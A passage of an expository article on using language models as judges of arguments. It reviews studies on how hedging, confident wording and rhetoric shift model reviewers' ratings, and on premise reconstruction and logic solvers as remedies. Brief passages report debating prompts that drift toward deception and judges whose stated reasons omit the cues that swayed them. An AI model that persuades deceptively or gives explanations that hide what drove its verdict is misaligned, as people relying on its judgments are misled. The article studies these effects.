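| Evidence framing | Stresses the comparisons reported | Plays down the method's advantage | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty stance | States claims and novelty assertively | States them cautiously | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
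| Scope | Frames the findings broadly | Ties them to the settings tested | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions | Announces them explicitly | Works them into the text | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical register | More formal | Plainer | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | More sophisticated | Simpler | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The share of reviews that rated a paper acceptable changed by 13 percentage points with evidence framing, 12 with novelty stance and 9 with scope. Vocabulary and syntax, the most purely stylistic of the six features, made almost no difference.

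Scope looks like content, since a broader claim needs more evidence. Novelty stance is also mostly content, since it determines how much a paper claims and how firmly. Evidence framing is closer to style, because the reported numbers should stay the same whatever the emphasis. But a rewriter told to play down an advantage could easily remove a premise by cutting the sentence that compares Main Street with other streets.

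Li and colleagues told the rewriters to preserve the findings and the limits of the evidence, but did not require each sentence to keep its meaning. Their automatic checks covered only structural features such as citations, labels and file paths. Some rewritten papers may therefore have claimed more or less than the originals.

The reviewers' soundness ratings are hard to defend. They should have stayed the same if the rewrites changed only style, and fallen for the bolder versions if those claimed more on the same evidence. Instead, evidence framing and novelty stance produced larger gaps in soundness and contribution ratings than in presentation ratings. A higher contribution rating is easier to justify, since a broader finding matters more if it is true.

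This is discouraging for neutral rewriting, because the reviewers were hardly affected by vocabulary and syntax, which a faithful rewriter can freely simplify, but were affected a lot by the scope and strength of each claim, which it has to preserve. Telling the reviewers to be strict and not to reward presentation lowered ratings by 1.36 points on average but didn't make the reviewers consistently less sensitive to rewording.

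### Hedges and confidence

Hedges are the clearest example of wording that carries information. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, an early study of how judges treat hedges, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers to factual questions and asked judges whether each answer matched a reference. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers without such phrases and 73.7% with them. On a sample of 100 answers, human judges were 87.3% accurate without the phrases and 87.0% accurate with them.

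Later studies found a similar penalty in tasks where hedges matter more. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models that assessed job interviews gave hedged answers an average score of 2.61 and confident ones 3.28. Attempts to remove the bias narrowed the gap overall, but it persisted or widened in some models.

In *Style over Substance?*, the most detailed of these studies, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR papers, and six models reviewed both. The confident version got the higher score between 1.3 and 7 times as often as the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. All six reviewers also gave the confident versions better marks for soundness and evidence.

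Hedges had a more consistent effect than emphatic words. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, all three reviewers they tested gave lower scores. Removing words such as "clearly" made a significant difference to only one of the three. But the cautious versions were extreme, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the original papers. Removing hedges from normal prose may matter less, since the confident versions scored significantly higher than the originals with two reviewers and significantly lower with two others.

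The instructions for both versions forbade any change to the claims. But in a sample passage that Macharla Vasu and colleagues print, the confident version changes the claim that papers in different styles differ in content to the claim that they "invariably differ". One exception would disprove the confident claim but not the original. A careful prompt and a strong rewriter evidently don't guarantee that a claim stays as strong or as weak as it was.

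An argument judge that penalises hedging often lowers scores it should raise, because a hedged conclusion needs less support than a confident one. Neutral rewriting can't correct this, because a faithful rewriter has to keep the hedge. It could standardise the wording of hedges, for example by replacing "I would hesitate to swear to it, but" with "probably". That would remove differences in style between equally cautious writers, though the rewriter would have to judge how cautious each writer meant to be.

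Another, more general reason to leave wording alone is that confidence can be evidence that a premise is true. People who have checked a claim tend to state it precisely, and honest writers hedge when they are unsure. This matters more for soundness than for validity. The evidence gets weaker once writers know that a model will grade them and that confidence raises the grade.

### Whether persuasive arguments tend to be true

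If persuasive arguments are usually the correct ones, removing what makes them persuasive could make a judge less accurate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this. Two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge that had not seen the story chose between them. Model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive, which Khan and colleagues measured by how often they won.

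When model judges heard from only one adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time, they were right 54% of the time. More persuasive advisers made them less accurate, the opposite of what happened when judges heard both sides. Rating one argument alone is more like hearing from a single adviser, since no opponent points out its flaws.

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved debating instructions in seven families, such as logic, flattery and deception. They repeatedly discarded the less successful instructions in each family and had a model write variants of the rest. In one experiment, which used a small model and only ten questions, instructions that won more debates also led to more accurate judgments on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. The researchers deliberately kept one family bad at debating, which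 may account for part of the correlation.

In an example run, logical strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues warn against optimising for persuasion alone, because doing so can reward deception.

Neither experiment separates style from content. Khan and colleagues generated up to 16 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive, which may have had better evidence or just better prose. Debaters could also quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. A good neutral rewrite would keep the evidence and the quotations, so it might preserve most of what helped the judge. A direct test would give the judge neutral rewrites of the same debates. If accuracy fell even though the rewrites were faithful, the style must have carried useful information.

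### A checking routine

Comparing lists of claims takes less work than any other check. A model other than the rewriter lists the claims in the original and, in a separate call, those in the rewrite. A program or a person then matches the two lists. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) has a prompt that is a useful starting point. It was written for GPT-6 Astra to put peer reviews into a neutral format, and it requires the model to keep every distinct technical point, add none and merge duplicates. It also limits each point to 25 words, which is risky for a claim list because a qualification such as "in most cases" is the easiest thing to cut. The model listing the claims should copy hedges, numbers and words of quantity exactly.

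The next step is to test entailment, that is, whether one text guarantees what the other claims. The test has to run in both directions, because each direction catches different errors:

| Change in the rewrite | Does the original guarantee the rewrite? | Does the rewrite guarantee the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording only | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves out the similar streets | Yes | No |
| Turns "fell 12%" into "fell" | Yes | No |
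| Turns "probably cut" into "cut" | No | Yes |
| Adds "as a result of the lanes" | No | Yes |

Checking only whether the rewrite still covers the original would miss the deleted hedge and the added cause. A general similarity score can miss almost all changes. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared numerical representations of the passages and found a similarity of 0.998 out of 1 for the cautious versions of the ICLR papers. AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text is consistent with another, averaged 0.895 across both directions. That score rose to 0.935 when they removed hedges and emphatic words, so those words were partly responsible for the lower score.

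The average score of 0.895 may be misleading because about 72% of the sentences in the cautious versions were identical to the originals. If those sentences scored close to 1, the rest averaged only about 0.63. It is therefore better to test each claim separately, score each direction on its own and look at the lowest scores.

Models are unreliable at checking what a rewrite lost or added. In the earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, judges noticed a deleted hedge only 21% of the time. A simple program can help by listing every number, hedge, word of quantity and connective that appears in one text but not in the other. It won't overlook a missing "probably", but it will also flag many harmless changes, such as "roughly" replaced by "about".

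People should then compare a fairly large random sample of rewrites with the originals, without seeing the judge's ratings. If 10 out of 200 rewrites are faulty, the true fault rate is probably between 3% and 9%. Even finding no faults in 100 rewrites only shows that the rate is probably below about 3%. The evaluator should include a larger share of heated arguments, because the rewriter changes more in them, and correct for this when estimating the overall rate.

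The last check is to have the judge rate the original and the rewrite in separate calls, and to read the cases where the verdict reverses. The rewrite may have removed rhetoric that had misled the judge, or it may have changed the argument, and the only way to find out is to compare the two texts.

Many reversals will happen by chance. When Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points out of 10. Extreme scores are especially likely to move. In Li and colleagues' standard reviews, stressing the evidence raised the rating by an average of 1.05 points if the original had scored 1 to 3, but lowered it by 0.19 if the original had scored 8 to 10. Part of this is probably regression to the mean, since an unusually low score tends to rise on a second reading even if the text hasn't changed.

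Rating the original twice shows how many reversals to expect by chance. Suppose 60 of 500 verdicts reverse after rewriting, and 40 reverse when the judge rereads the original. Rewriting then accounts for only about 20 of the 60. Checking reversals also can't replace checking the random sample, because the rewriter can drop a premise without changing the judge's verdict.

If a rewrite fails a check, the rewriter can try again with the missing or added claim pointed out. If the second attempt also fails, the judge should rate the original. In a pairwise comparison, the judge should then see both originals.

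## Asking for premises and conclusion before the rating

Structure-first prompting keeps the argument's original wording and asks the judge to write out the premises and conclusion before rating it. A good reconstruction explicitly states the assumptions needed to fill any gap in the reasoning, whereas a faithful rewrite must preserve the gap.

### The procedure

1. Copy out the conclusion, including words such as "probably".
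2. List the stated premises in plain words, with one claim in each.
3. Ask how the conclusion could be false even if all the stated premises were true.
4. Add the weakest premise that would rule this out, and mark it as added.
5. Estimate how likely each added premise is, given the stated ones.
6. Rate how well the stated premises support the conclusion.

The judge identifies the conclusion first because it needs the conclusion to pick out the premises meant to support it. The conclusion can be hard to find. In the bus-lane letter, for example, it is inside the insult about people who enjoy gridlock.

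A prompt that follows these steps could read:

> Write down the conclusion of the argument below, keeping any words that express certainty or doubt. Then list and number its stated premises in plain language, keeping every claim but leaving out praise and insults. Next, describe how these premises could be true and the conclusion false. Add the weakest premise that would rule this out and label it "added". Say how likely the added premise is if the stated premises are true. Finally, rate from 1 to 10 how well the stated premises support the conclusion. Give no credit for an added premise unless the stated premises make it likely.

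For the original letter, the judge should produce something like this:

> 1. All serious economists consider the bus lanes a triumph. (stated)
> 2. Traffic on Main Street fell 12% in the year after the lanes opened. (stated)
> 3. Nothing else reduced traffic on Main Street that year. (added)
>
> Conclusion: The lanes cut traffic.

With premise 3, the conclusion follows, as long as the fall wasn't a random fluctuation. But the letter gives no reason to believe premise 3, so the judge should give a low rating, perhaps the same 4 out of 10 it gave the plain version in the earlier example.

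Once an argument is written as premises and a conclusion, a program can check the inference, and developers can train models on good reconstructions. In the simplest version of this method, the judge does every step itself.

### Charitable repair

The main danger is that the judge repairs a bad argument and then rates the repaired version. Filling in premises the writer probably meant is normal and usually fair, but any argument can be made valid by adding some premise. For example, "Main Street has a bakery, so the lanes cut traffic" becomes valid with the added premise "If Main Street has a bakery, the lanes cut traffic". A judge that checks only whether the conclusion follows from the completed list of premises can therefore pass every argument, which is another form of score collapse.

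The table shows what four arguments for the same conclusion need.

| Stated evidence | Added premise | Is the added premise likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Main Street has a bakery | If Main Street has a bakery, the lanes cut traffic | No |
| Traffic fell 12% after the lanes opened | Nothing else reduced traffic on Main Street that year | Unclear |
| Traffic fell 12%, but stayed level on similar streets | The lanes were the only relevant difference between the streets | Fairly |
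| Traffic fell 12%, and fell 12% on similar streets too | Main Street escaped whatever cut traffic elsewhere, and only the lanes cut traffic there | Hardly |

All four arguments are valid after the repair, which moves the flaw from the inference to the added premise. The judge must therefore also rate that premise to tell the arguments apart.

A little probability shows why this works. Let S be the stated premises, A the added premise and C the conclusion. If S and A together guarantee C, then:

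P(C | S) = P(A | S) + P(not A | S) × P(C | S and not A)

Suppose two judges both think there is a 20% chance that nothing else reduced traffic. The last term is the probability that bus lanes helped, given that something else did too. One judge favours bus lanes and sets it at 0.5, while the other is sceptical and sets it at 0.1. Their probabilities for the conclusion are 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60 and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, even though they agree about the added premise. A validity rating based mainly on P(A | S) should therefore depend less on whether the judge already believed the conclusion, though a judge's opinions can also affect how likely it finds the added premise.

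This only works if the judge adds the weakest premise that makes the argument valid. An uncharitable judge could add "Whatever happens after a change is caused by it", which also makes the letter's argument valid but is obviously false. In a pairwise comparison, it is worth checking whether the added premises are equally weak on both sides, because a biased reconstruction can look as rigorous as a fair one.

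### Whether models find the missing premise

*MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) tested this step on real misinformation. The researchers collected 184 false health claims that cite a genuine scientific publication, and used fact-checkers' articles to work out how each claim misrepresents its source. In one example, a study found that the coronavirus spike protein inhibits DNA repair, and the false claim is that COVID-19 vaccines do too. The missing premise is that the protein produced by the vaccine behaves like the one in the virus.

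Annotators wrote out the missing premises and assigned each to one of nine fallacies, which are recognised types of faulty reasoning. When GPT-4 was given an annotator's premise, it named the right fallacy in 74–77% of cases, depending on the prompt. When it had to write the premise itself, its accuracy fell to 29–32%. The accuracy of Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, fell from 49–65% to about 20%.

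The comparison exaggerates how bad models are at finding missing premises. An annotator wrote each premise to express one particular fallacy, so the premise strongly hints at the label. GPT-4 did better in a human check of 240 answers, where its premises would have filled the gap in the argument in an estimated 67% to 87% of cases, compared with 17% to 23% for Llama 2. GPT-4 both wrote a workable premise and correctly named the fallacy in it in only about half of all cases, but for an argument judge, the workable premise matters more than the fallacy's name.

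Often an argument also has no single correct reconstruction. The vaccine claim could rest on the assumption that the two proteins behave alike, or on a failure to notice that there are two. Human annotators also varied, and on average each found only about 73% of the gaps in the final reconstructions. An evaluator should therefore expect two good reconstructions of the same argument to differ, and can't compare a judge's list with a reference list word by word.

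Glockner and colleagues point out that the gap is often visible only with further information from the study. The same is true of the letter. Without information about the ring road, a judge can still list "nothing else reduced traffic" as an assumption, but it can't determine that the assumption is false. *MISSCI* also contains only false claims, so we can't use it to measure how often a model adds a dubious premise to an argument that doesn't need one.

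### One call or two

An evaluator can ask for the reconstruction and the rating in one prompt, or make two calls and show the judge only the reconstruction in the second. One prompt costs less to run, and the judge can refer to the original if its list leaves something out. However, the original's loaded phrases also stay in the judge's context while it rates the argument.

A judge may list an argument's premises and conclusion first and still not base its rating on them. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels giving an answer's supposed date or author shifted judges' verdicts, but none of the judges' written justifications mentioned the labels. Many current models also reason at length before they write their visible answer, so a judge could settle on a rating before it writes the first premise. To guarantee that the rating doesn't depend directly on the original prose, the list has to be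 rated in a separate call that doesn't include that prose.

#### What a separate call costs

*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) measured the downside of this guarantee. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 used four methods to compare 1,500 pairs of answers, mostly to questions and chatbot requests. Each pair appeared in both orders, because a judge should prefer the same answer whichever comes first.

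| Method | What the judge sees when it decides | Agreement with people: Claude, GPT-5 | Verdict changes with order: Claude, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Both answers | 75.3%, 75.8% | 11%, 8% |
| Structured, one call | Both answers and its own notes on the evidence | 76.0%, 75.6% | 9%, 8% |
| Evidence lock, two calls | Only the notes | 71.7%, 70.0% | 19%, 16% |
| Pointwise lock, three calls | Only notes made on each answer separately | 67.3%, 69.2% | 19%, 13% |

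Writing notes first made almost no difference, but removing the answers lowered agreement by 4 to 6 percentage points and roughly doubled the share of verdicts that depended on order. Removing the answers also took more computation. Claude wrote an average of 1,864 tokens (word fragments) per judgment in the structured method, 4,183 with the evidence lock and 6,825 with the pointwise lock.

A loss of 4 to 6 points is large compared with the possible gain. In the earlier made-up example, rhetoric lowers accuracy by 20 points in 30% of arguments, so removing its effect completely would gain only 6 points. The pointwise lock is the natural way to compare two arguments because it reconstructs each one separately, but it had the lowest agreement with people for both judges.

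Part of the drop might not be a real loss. The target was human preference, and people can also prefer an answer for its style, so a judge without access to the style may be right to agree with them less. This wouldn't explain why the verdicts came to depend more on order, though. The notes probably left out distinctions that the judge needed and couldn't recover without the answers. Singh cautions that the lock changes several things at once, including the number of calls, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

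This drawback may be smaller for arguments. Notes on a chatbot answer can hardly capture everything that makes the answer good, whereas a complete reconstruction of an argument contains everything its validity depends on. But if the first call drops the comparison with similar streets, a judge in a second call can't detect the omission. The checks for neutral rewrites apply here too, except that an unstated premise is not an error if it is marked as added.

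#### Committing to evidence first

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, got a much better result from a similar idea, which they call Proof-Before-Preference. Before stating any preference, the judge must write notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, and quote or point to the passage that supports each note. It then scores both summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only these notes, and adds up the scores to reach a verdict.

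Tapwal and colleagues compared this protocol with a direct question and with a simpler prompt that only named the four criteria. Five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main experiments, one model had written both summaries in each pair as paraphrases of the same content, so a tie was usually the right verdict. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92.

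The researchers then changed cues that should not matter. They labelled each summary as written by either a language model or an older summarising program. In other tests they padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more confident. The ranges in the table cover the five judges.

| Measure | Direct question | Criteria named | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
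| Ties with labels | 0% | 8–22% | 83–93% |
| Verdicts changed after swapped labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Verdicts shifted towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Verdicts shifted towards the confident summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |

The last row is the closest to a test of rhetoric, and there the protocol removed nearly all of the effect. When the prompt named the criteria without asking for evidence, the shift was larger than with the direct question. One likely reason is that the criteria included "fluency", which justifies higher ratings for polished or assertive writing. A prompt for rating validity should not include fluency as a criterion.

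When the summaries were labelled, judges that answered the direct question chose the first summary in 75% to 100% of cases. Swapping the two labels changed this little, so the judges were not simply favouring whichever summary carried the language-model label. Proof-Before-Preference still kept the verdicts stable, but it is less clear what it protected them from.

A larger problem is that Tapwal and colleagues don't report how accurate the protocol is on pairs where one summary is better. Score collapse could therefore explain some of its stability, since calling every pair a tie would have been right for most of the paraphrased summaries. The researchers could have tested accuracy by comparing a language model's summaries with those of older programs, since their judges preferred the language model's at least 97% of the time, but they don't give separate results for each prompt.

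These results don't necessarily conflict with Singh's. The prompt that Tapwal and colleagues print still includes the document and both summaries, so the judges could read them despite being told to "use only the notes". The judges were also much smaller than Singh's, and small judges that never called a tie when asked directly had more to gain from taking notes first. Singh also measured agreement with people, while Tapwal and colleagues measured stability.

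Together, the two experiments favour a single call in which the model must quote evidence before giving its rating. A separate call makes sense if tests show that rhetoric still shifts the ratings and that the reconstructions rarely omit a premise.

### Structure in fallacy classification

Most other tests of structured prompts ask the model to name the fallacy in a text. That task is related to judging validity, but the two can have different right answers.

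#### Why premises and conclusion came last

*Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of prompting models to classify fallacies in seven sets of texts, including online comments, news and US presidential debates. It tested seven models, from GPT-4 down to open models with 7 billion parameters, none of them specially trained for the task.

| What the model does before it names the fallacy | Average rank (lower is better) | Unusable answers |
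|---|---|---|
| Summarises or paraphrases the text, then analyses whether it is reasonable | 4.13 | 12.3% |
| Reasons step by step | 4.33 | 6.0% |
| Analyses whether the text is reasonable | 4.35 | 15.1% |
| Reads definitions of the fallacies | 4.65 | 4.1% |
| Writes its own definitions | 4.77 | 2.9% |
| Nothing | 4.90 | 5.0% |
| Extracts premises and conclusion, then checks whether the premises entail the conclusion | 5.84 | 12.5% |

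An unusable answer names a fallacy that isn't on the list or says that a fallacious text contains none. Pan and colleagues attribute the last-place result to the formal definition of a fallacy, which they say led the models to concentrate on whether the premises entail the conclusion instead of recognising the type of fallacy.

An example makes this explanation plausible. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (Jeong, Jang and Park, 2025) gives "Annie must like Starbucks because all girls like Starbucks" as a case of faulty generalisation. Once the judge adds the harmless premise that Annie is a girl, the argument is valid, but the premise that all girls like Starbucks is false. A model that extracts the premises and checks the inference could therefore label the reasoning valid. The test would count this as a mistake, even though it is the correct answer for a judge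 that rates validity separately from truth.

The last-place result is therefore weaker evidence against reconstruction than it seems. Rating validity means checking whether the premises support the conclusion, so this step doesn't distract from the task. For everyday arguments, though, the prompt should ask about the degree of support rather than strict entailment.

The results also differ widely between models, which the average doesn't show. On MAFALDA, a set of 200 texts with 23 kinds of fallacy, extracting premises and conclusion worked better than any other prompt for four of the five smaller models. Qwen2.5 14B's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives every kind of fallacy equal weight, was 45.9 with this prompt and 33.0 with its best single prompt. Pan and colleagues tried two wordings of the premises-and-conclusion prompt, which gave it two chances to do well, but a gain of 13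 points is probably more than luck. The prompt never ranked among the two best multi-step prompts for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so smaller models may benefit from instructions that larger ones don't need.

GPT-4 called fallacious texts sound more often than Llama 3, a much smaller model, and did so for most of the texts about COVID-19. In the presidential debates, GPT-4 favoured causal labels such as slippery slope, while Llama 3 favoured appeals to emotion and personal attacks. These errors come from the three best prompts for each set of texts, so extracting premises doesn't explain them. But they suggest that a capable model may tend to judge arguments reasonable, which would make charitable repair more likely.

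#### Showing the logical relations

Lei and Huang (2024), in *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree*, gave models a different kind of structure, a tree with connecting words at the branches and claims at the ends. Their method finds connecting words such as "because", "therefore" and "likewise", and sorts them into ten relations, such as cause, contrast and analogy. A grammatical parser then finds the two pieces of text that each word connects. The rationale is that the connecting words in a fallacy often imply a relation that the claims don't support.

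The only word in the bus-lane letter that appears on Lei and Huang's list of connecting words is "after", which expresses time. The tree would therefore show a sequence of events, whereas the letter concludes that one event caused the other. That is a fair diagnosis of the letter, but the tree wouldn't identify the conclusion or the missing premise.

Lei and Huang trained models with and without the trees. With the trees, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 improved its F1 score by up to about 3.4 points for detecting fallacies and up to 6.7 points for naming them. The effect varied by fallacy. On one set of teaching examples, the score for circular reasoning rose from 62 to 76, but the scores for personal attacks and appeals to emotion fell by 1 to 2 points. Lei and Huang suggest that these two fallacies depend more on emotional language than on logical relations.

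GPT-3.5 received no training and simply worked out the logical structure before answering. Its F1 for detecting fallacies rose from 25 to 75 on Argotario, a set of short answers to questions. The precision, recall and accuracy that Lei and Huang report make it possible to calculate how often the model wrongly flagged texts without a fallacy:

| Texts | Fallacies flagged, before and after | Other texts wrongly flagged, before and after |
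|---|---|---|
| Argotario | 15% → 76% | 2% → 53% |
| Reddit comments | 15% → 83% | 14% → 63% |
| Climate articles | 8% → 77% | 7% → 66% |

Most of the improvement came from a change of threshold. GPT-3.5 hardly ever reported a fallacy without the structure, but reported one in most texts with it. On the Reddit comments, it also became better at telling texts with fallacies from texts without them, but on Argotario its final accuracy of 66% was slightly below the 68% it would have got by calling everything a fallacy. On the climate articles, the two main trained models also flagged every text when they used the trees, yet their F1 still improved.

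A prompt that asks the judge to look for gaps could easily lead it to mark down good and bad arguments alike. Everyday arguments all leave some premise unstated, and the judge may treat any premise it has to add as a flaw.

#### Counterarguments, explanations and goals

Jeong and colleagues have a model write a counterargument to the text, an explanation of the text's reasoning and a statement of its goal, rather than list its premises and conclusion. The model turns each of these three into a question about the text and ranks the questions by how confident it is in the answer each one leads to. It then names the fallacy, using a prompt that contains all three questions and their ranking.

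GPT-4's accuracy rose on all five sets of texts. The smallest gain was from 32% to 40% on propaganda in news articles, and the largest was from 18% to 78% on climate articles. A gain of 60 points is surprising for a change of prompt, especially since the resulting accuracy is far higher than that of earlier models trained for the task. The experiment needs repeating on newer models before anyone relies on the result. The rise from 36% to 86% on COVID-19 texts seems to rest on only 14 examples, because all the accuracy figures for that set are multiples of one fourteenth.

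Jeong and colleagues found that questions based on explanations helped most and questions based on counterarguments helped least. The finding about counterarguments may not apply to the third step of the reconstruction procedure, because they didn't test the kind of question it asks. A counterargument can simply present the opposing view, for example that bus lanes are a waste of money. The third step asks for something narrower, a way for the conclusion to be false *while the stated premises are true*, such as the ring road.

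Questions about goals worked well for appeals to emotion, where the writer's purpose reveals the fallacy, but they are less suitable for rating validity. In the Starbucks example, the generated question is about the speaker's attitude towards girls, which is irrelevant to whether the premises support the conclusion. A judge that considers the writer's motives first may also penalise a sound argument because its author clearly wants to persuade.

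### Finding where rhetoric gets in

The most promising prompt structures require the judge to commit to something specific, such as a quoted passage or a named gap, while it can still read the original. A bare list of criteria can make judgments worse, especially if it mentions fluency, and a strict test of entailment suits few everyday arguments. Plain step-by-step reasoning ranked second for naming fallacies, but it tended to make persuasive additions to faulty mathematics more effective, so a prompt that works well for naming fallacies may work poorly for resisting persuasion.

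The fallacy tests can't show how well reconstruction reduces rhetorical bias, because they don't include plain and rhetorical versions of the same reasoning. Some even reward attention to tone, since a model has to notice emotional language to label an appeal to emotion. Of the experiments on structured prompts, only the one by Tapwal and colleagues changed the wording while keeping the content the same, and its judges compared summaries rather than arguments.

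The five versions of the bus-lane argument would test this more directly. The judge would rate each version first on its own, then with a reconstruction in the same call, and finally from the reconstruction alone.

If the judge still rates the confident version higher than the plain one, comparing the reconstructions can show where the rhetoric acts. If the two lists of premises are equivalent, the wording is affecting the rating directly, and rating the list in a separate call, without the original text, should help. If the list for the confident version has gained a helpful premise or lost an awkward one, the rhetoric has already changed the reconstruction. A separate call would then preserve the bias unless someone corrected the list first.

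## Checking the reconstructed argument with formal logic

A model that has reconstructed an argument can still misjudge whether the conclusion follows from the premises it listed. In a stricter version of structure-first prompting, the model translates its reconstruction into logical formulas, and a solver (a program that applies the rules of logic mechanically) checks whether the conclusion follows. The model then assesses only the premises.

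The solver searches for a case in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the argument is strictly valid. The formulas contain only symbols, so a boastful phrase or a believable conclusion can't change the result at this step. Both can still influence the model when it writes the formulas and when it rates the premises.

### A loop of reconstruction and checking

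Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, used this method to find criticisms in peer reviews that depend on false premises about the paper. Their system, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, works in a loop:

1. The model copies out the criticism's conclusion and stated reasons word for word.
2. With the reviewed paper at hand, it lists all the premises, including unstated ones, translates the list into formulas and drafts a proof.
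3. It picks out the premises that the proof needs and writes a short program for Z3, a widely used solver. If the conclusion is itself one of these premises, the proof is circular and the model returns to step 2.
4. Z3 checks whether the conclusion follows. If not, the model returns to step 2.
5. The model translates the formulas back into English.
6. It compares this English version with the original criticism. If the two don't match, it explains why and returns to step 2.

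The loop ends when a reconstruction passes both checks or after ten rounds, and it took about three rounds on average. Step 5 matters because the solver checks the formulas, not the first English list, so the faithfulness check has to cover what the formulas mean.

| | Single attempt | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Valid according to the solver | 89.5% | 100% |
| Faithfulness, rated by people from 1 to 5 | 2.91 | 4.47 |
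| Passed both checks | 36.9% | 93.5% |

The perfect validity figure mostly reflects the design, since the system keeps rewriting each argument until it passes the solver's check. It also measures the validity of the reconstructions, not of the reviewers' reasoning. The rise in faithfulness is more informative. In one example, a reviewer said it would be interesting to see a cheaper variant of a method. The single attempt turned this into a claim that the researchers *should* have tried the variant, while the loop kept the weaker conclusion.

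#### Agreement with experts on the premises

The solver doesn't check whether the premises are true, so the model has to decide. To test this step, 15 graduate students in AI annotated 1,748 premises from 422 arguments, and eight models rated the same premises. An argument counted as misinformed if at least one premise was false. The table compares rating each premise with rating the whole argument once. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of misinformed arguments a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Kappa measures agreement between ratings on a five-point scale. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

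| Model | F1, whole argument | F1, by premise | Kappa, whole argument | Kappa, by premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.218 | 0.481 | 0.182 | 0.353 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.137 | 0.466 | 0.124 | 0.402 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.157 | 0.462 | 0.120 | 0.261 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.146 | 0.298 | 0.091 | 0.176 |

Rating the premises separately brought the models much closer to the experts, but agreement was still only moderate. Some of the rise in F1 may come from the rule that one false premise is enough, because F1 tends to be higher when more cases belong to the category. But kappa rose too, so this can't be the whole explanation. The experts also found it hard to agree on whole arguments that mixed true and false premises, so their premise ratings may have been a more consistent standard to match.

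These scores measure soundness more than validity, because they cover the reviewer's stated premises as well as the added ones. To rate validity, a judge should take the stated premises as given and assess only the added ones.

### Training models on reconstructions

The *ReviewScore* loop works less well outside peer review. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, found that it often distorted inductive arguments, which generalise from cases, by presenting them as deductive ones. Their new engine makes four changes:

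- It looks for fallacies first, and skips the solver if the argument's form is invalid.
- It gives the model templates for different types of argument.
- It splits the faithfulness check into accuracy, completeness and parsimony, which means leaving out unnecessary premises such as rhetorical statements.
- The solver deletes any premise that no proof of the conclusion uses.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared pairs of reconstructions and chose the more faithful one. Leaving out ties, it preferred the older loop's reconstruction to the new engine's in only 21.4% of cases. It preferred those of GPT-5.2, given a plain prompt and a lot of reasoning, in 48.8%, so the new engine was barely more faithful than a strong model working alone. The new engine's clear advantage was that all its reconstructions were valid, compared with 80.8% of GPT-5.2's. A human expert agreed with 89.5% of Claude's choices and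 found 207 of 209 translations into formulas correct.

Deleting unused premises can make an argument look weaker than it is, because separate pieces of evidence add up in everyday arguments, even though a proof needs only one way to reach the conclusion. One argument in the paper is that abortion is like contraception because both prevent the development of a potential human being, and that the morning-after pill makes the comparison even closer. The solver deleted the premise about the pill because the proof worked without it. *ReviewScore* has a similar example, in which a reviewer complained that a paper left two questions unanswered, but the final reconstruction included the complaint about only one of them.

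Ryu and colleagues used the engine to produce Arguinas, a set of 3,175 arguments with reconstructions. The reconstructions have eight premises on average, and about 41% of the premises are unstated in the original arguments. They trained small Qwen3 models to write such reconstructions and then trained them on seven other tasks. The table compares these models with models trained only on the seven tasks, using scores from 0 to 100.

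| Task | 4 billion parameters: task only → with reconstructions | 8 billion parameters: task only → with reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Argument quality (WebisArgQuality20) | 39.4 → 41.0 | 35.0 → 37.8 |
| Argument quality (UKPConvArg2) | 92.4 → 92.8 | 92.5 → 92.9 |
| Argument quality (WebisCMV20) | 53.8 → 56.0 | 53.3 → 56.7 |
| Novelty of an argument | 52.0 → 52.5 | 53.1 → 53.4 |
| Finding the unstated premise | 86.5 → 90.8 | 91.7 → 92.6 |
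| Legal arguments | 47.2 → 58.5 | 54.7 → 62.9 |
| Logical reasoning | 74.1 → 79.0 | 84.5 → 85.4 |

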